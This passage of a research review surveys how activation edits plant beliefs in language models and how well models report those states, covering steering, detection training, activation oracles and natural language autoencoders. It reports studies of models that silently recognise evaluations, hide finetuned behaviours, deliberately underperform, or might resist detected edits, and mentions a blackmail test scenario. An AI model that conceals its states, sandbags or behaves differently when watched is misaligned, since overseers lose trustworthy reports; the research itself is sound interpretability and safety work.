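Keeping edits to a natural size is a sensible minimum, but the example with two entries shows that it is not enough. Limiting their size can also make edits too weak. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output. The boundaries of these regions are sharper in larger and more thoroughly trained models. If an edit is too small to leave its region, the model has no new belief to report.

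Copying a whole activation from a real run ensures that the model can reach the resulting state. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copies activations from a correct run into a mistaken one and adds two useful controls. One copies from a correct run on a different prompt, to test whether any correct-looking state would have the same effect. The other copies from another mistaken run on the same prompt, to test whether any change at all would have that effect.

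But a copied activation can still be out of place. One from a conversation about rain may be very odd after a prompt about sunshine. It also carries over everything else the model was representing. Ou's copied activations, for example, may have included a plan to write about quarks. Mishra and colleagues proved that even if an edit exactly reproduces an activation from another prompt, the activations almost surely stop matching at the next token.

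Sham edits test whether any disturbance of the same size would produce the report. Kulveit replaced each concept vector with random noise of equal length. The noise raised the average probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts, so the size of the edit alone cannot explain the reports. But two vectors of equal length may disturb a model very differently, and much of the noise may have little effect on later layers. A stricter sham edit uses a vector for another real concept, adjusted to change the model's output by the same amount.

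Varying the strength of the edit produces a dose-response curve. The experimenter should plot the self-report, the behaviour used to verify the belief, and text quality together. A report that changes with the behaviour while the text is still fluent is better evidence of tracking than one that changes only when the text starts to break down. The curve may not be smooth, because the output can change suddenly when an activation crosses into another stable region.

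An experimenter can vary an edit's direction as well as its strength. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) turned activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length and recorded the smallest angle at which later layers responded strongly. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took copied activations that had worked and replaced them with others of the same length that were less and less similar to them. The same test on self-reports would show how much of the planted state must remain for the model to report it.

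The most demanding remedy is to plant the same belief in different ways and check whether the self-reports agree. A prompt, a steering vector, a copied activation and SDF each have different side effects, so no single side effect could easily explain a report that changed in the same way under all of them, though a shared habit of answering still could. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering changed what models said about themselves, but the effect largely vanished when the researchers removed twelve directions linked to shortcuts in answering. Removing twelve random directions left the effect intact.

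Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. As the experiment with many-example prompts showed, two methods can produce the same behaviour through different states. If a model reports a belief it acquired by reading but doesn't report the same belief when a steering vector is used to plant it, the model may be unable to report the edited state, or the vector may never have planted the belief.

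## Can models be trained to report planted states, and does the skill carry over to natural ones?

Most of the models in these experiments had never been trained to report planted states, which may explain some of their failures. Ferrara's models, for example, could name an injected pain state once he had trained them to. Perez and Long foresaw that it would be hard to get correct answers to train on.

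Activation edits supply correct answers for training a model to report its states. An experimenter can run the same prompt with and without a tornado vector added to the model's activations, and the correct reports are "tornado" and "nothing", respectively. Because the prompt is identical, the model can learn to give both answers only by using its activations. The experimenter can also make thousands of examples easily. However, the correct answers are based on what the experimenter added, which may differ from what the model came to believe.

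### Learning to notice injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added concept vectors only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry information about the injection into its reply. The first version of their paper used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 40 training concepts. Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and gave false alarms in 6.7% of runs without an injection. After training, at the best injection strength, it detected 19 of 20 new concepts and named 17 of the 20 (85%), with no false alarms in 60 runs. At two and a half times that strength, it detected just as many but named only 55% of the concepts.

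The revised version covers seven models, 500 training concepts and 121 new ones. In half of the training examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained random noise or no injection, and the model had to deny having an injected thought. The table shows results for five of the models on new concepts.

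| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave false alarms. But DeepSeek did much worse than in the first version, so the 85% looks like a best case. The two versions used different concepts, strengths and training examples, and it is unclear which difference caused the drop.

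The trained Gemma model did well on the mismatch test, which untrained open models had failed. When asked about a different concept, it still named the injected one 89% of the time. It also correctly rejected 94% of noise vectors with the same length as concept vectors.

The skill did not extend to every way of injecting a concept. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made new vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of those pointing in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. This suggests that Gemma had learned to recognise one family of vectors rather than to detect anything unusual, which makes transfer to natural states less likely.

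Training also made Gemma worse at other tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight change at 90% strength kept detection high but restored only part of the lost performance.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided a bias toward answering yes by training models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task. Averaged over layers and strengths, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training on random noise raised it only to 14.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 16.8% to 28.3%.

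Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to a task the models had not practised, judging which of two injections was stronger. In one version of the training, the small model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so this average is little evidence of skill. At the best combination of layer and strength, the model reached 100%, compared with 49.9% before training, so the training probably did carry over to some extent under favourable conditions.

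### What happens to tests that use edits

A model that detects edits may behave differently in any test that uses them. If an experimenter steers a model towards believing it is talking to a real user, the model might notice the steering and conclude it is in a test. In the rain example, the model might report an injected thought about rain and still believe the weather is dry. That report would be correct, but the experimenter would have failed to plant the belief.

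So far, detection has not helped models resist edits. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, before and after detection training. All five gave the wrong answers more often after training, with Gemma's rate rising from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

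The researchers had not trained these models to act on what they detected, so a model with a reason to resist might respond differently. This concern is greater for more capable models such as Opus 4.1, which sometimes noticed injections without special training.

### Learning to predict what an edit would do

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses edits to create a different kind of training question. For example, Qwen3-8B reads "Paris is the capital of" and predicts "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, perhaps to "Italy". They then give a copy of Qwen the original prompt, the location of the edit and the inserted activations, and train it to predict the recorded result.

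They did the same with changes to the text. A multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the copy had to predict how removing the hint would affect the answer. They also trained Llama to explain Qwen, to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The table shows how often each explainer predicted both whether the answer changed and what it became.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effects of activation edits | Effects of removing a hint |
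|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen's advantage on the activation edits may arise because a copy of Qwen can more easily read activations in Qwen's format, though Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage as privileged access to its own internals. A third task was to describe what kinds of text activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Two close relatives of that model did as well as the model itself. A much larger Llama model's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 out of 100 when the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations, as Li and colleagues also suggest.

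The hint task has a different alternative explanation. A copy of Qwen can answer the question itself to work out what Qwen would answer without the hint. Plunkett and colleagues note that this self-simulation could also explain earlier experiments in which models predicted their own outputs, and that it would be only a very limited kind of introspection.

Self-explanation still has a practical benefit. With 0.8% of the training data for the description task, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own. However, the model being explained stays fixed while a copy of it trains, so the copy learns to describe the original and may be wrong about its own changed computations.

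### Reading activations with a separate model

Researchers can also train a separate model to read the activations instead of relying on the first model's report. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, they finetuned a model to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the aim and the word.

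An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything like a belief, by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, text inversion, as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles.

Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

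1. Take an activation h from a middle or late layer and scale it to length one.
2. Have one model, the verbalizer, describe h in ordinary English.
3. Have the other model, the reconstructor, turn the description back into an activation ĥ without seeing h.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ, and train both models to reduce it.

A description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The researchers measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

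fraction explained = 1 − (error using the description) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and using the description gives 0.15, the fraction of the error removed is 0.7. Initial training of the two models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation brought this fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, learn directions that someone has to inspect and label afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description replaces those directions in the newer method.

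### Checking the descriptions

Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also got better during training at revealing facts the researchers knew from the text, such as a user's occupation, though some gains were small.

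The researchers then used edited descriptions to change Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

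This resembles planting a belief about which answers earn a reward, because the edited description did not tell the model to choose an odd number. But the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. But these findings cover only claims about the text, because there is no independent record of what the model was thinking.

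### Evaluation awareness that the model did not state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its responses. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10, no response mentioned being tested. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

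The measure can also miss awareness. In a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did, probably because 50 tokens were a small sample of long responses.

The researchers couldn't observe the model's actual belief, so they checked whether the measure responded as expected to changes in the situation. The measure was usually higher on evaluations than in real use. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised it, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

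The steering result is partly circular. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have been describing the vector itself. The other comparisons changed the text, so the descriptions might reflect how much the text resembled a test rather than whether the model believed it was in one. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the grader to ignore descriptions that mentioned only a task's format or subject.

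Other work makes it unlikely that the descriptions contain only reconstructed text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models finetuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, and the descriptions contained different words for different models even where the text was the same.

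In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B tried to identify hidden attributes of texts, such as an essay writer's native language. It did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself, and this held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. A model's direct answer can therefore leave out information that its activations contain.

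Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer this method to asking the model whether it was in a test, because the question may prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not reached while producing its original answer, and because the model may not answer honestly. But the verbalizer is also a language model and may infer things that the activation does not contain. In a planted-belief test, the verbalizer could help verify the planted state without using the model's self-report. It would need to be checked on edited activations, which may differ from those it was trained to describe.

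### Does training on planted states improve reports of natural ones?

Plunkett and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of transfer. After planting preferences for characters such as Macbeth, they trained their models on correct reports of those preferences. They then tested the models on 100 new characters, asking, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The models had no planted preferences for these characters, so their choices depended on what they had learned before the planting.

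As with the planted preferences, the researchers estimated these natural ones from the models' choices, this time using 100 choices for each character. The correlation between the models' stated weights and these estimates rose after the training on reports, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This large improvement may not come from better self-knowledge. Models can guess many natural preferences from common sense, unlike the random planted ones, and the training may have taught them to express those guesses better on the required scale. The researchers also tested only one kind of process, choosing between options with several attributes.

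In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with behaviours instead of preferences. They finetuned many copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. On a benchmark of 56 other models, all trained not to confess, an AI agent using the adapter identified hidden behaviours in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

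In a test closer to natural states, the researchers started with a model that already had a hidden behaviour and trained an adapter using other behaviours planted on top of it. They tested two hidden behaviours, and with the adapter the model reported them in 8% and 10% of answers. The rates were 22% and 26% when the researchers instead added the hidden behaviour after training the adapter, and zero without an adapter.

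Some of the skill therefore carried over to behaviours that the adapter had never learned to report and that had been present throughout its training. But researchers had planted these behaviours too, so the test does not show that the skill carries over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. False reports also matter when success rates are this low. In a separate test with an adapter, models trained to underperform reported doing so deliberately in 33.0% of their answers, while models with other hidden bad behaviours falsely reported it in 15.8%.

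### Testing reports when nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can compare a model's reports of a natural state with an estimate of that state based on the model's behaviour, which is how Plunkett and colleagues estimated it. They would also need a comparison from outside the model, such as a second model that has had the same training on reports and guesses the first model's preferences.

Researchers can also change a natural state in a known direction without editing activations. For example, they might train a model to report planted beliefs about the weather, then have it read stories with varying evidence of rain and choose what to pack. Those choices would show how much each story changed its belief. If the training carries over, the model's reports should match its choices more closely than an untrained copy's reports match that copy's choices. They should also match its choices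 more closely than an outsider's predictions from the stories do.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose a test that does not require knowing the right answer in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They planted preferences for characters in Qwen3-32B and compared two stages of training. At the earlier stage, the model's choices correlated with the planted preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By the later stage, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on reports.

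The researchers then built 32 pairs of models by planting a new character's preferences at each stage. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one from the later stage reported accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both tasks, while the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for choosing.

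These results fit the idea that an accurate report and the choice it describes draw on the same stored preference. But every accurate reporter came from the later stage and every inaccurate one from the earlier stage, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the stages. The measure also requires knowing which added weights contain the preference. A belief from ordinary training has no separate set of weights, so researchers would first have to find where the model stores it.
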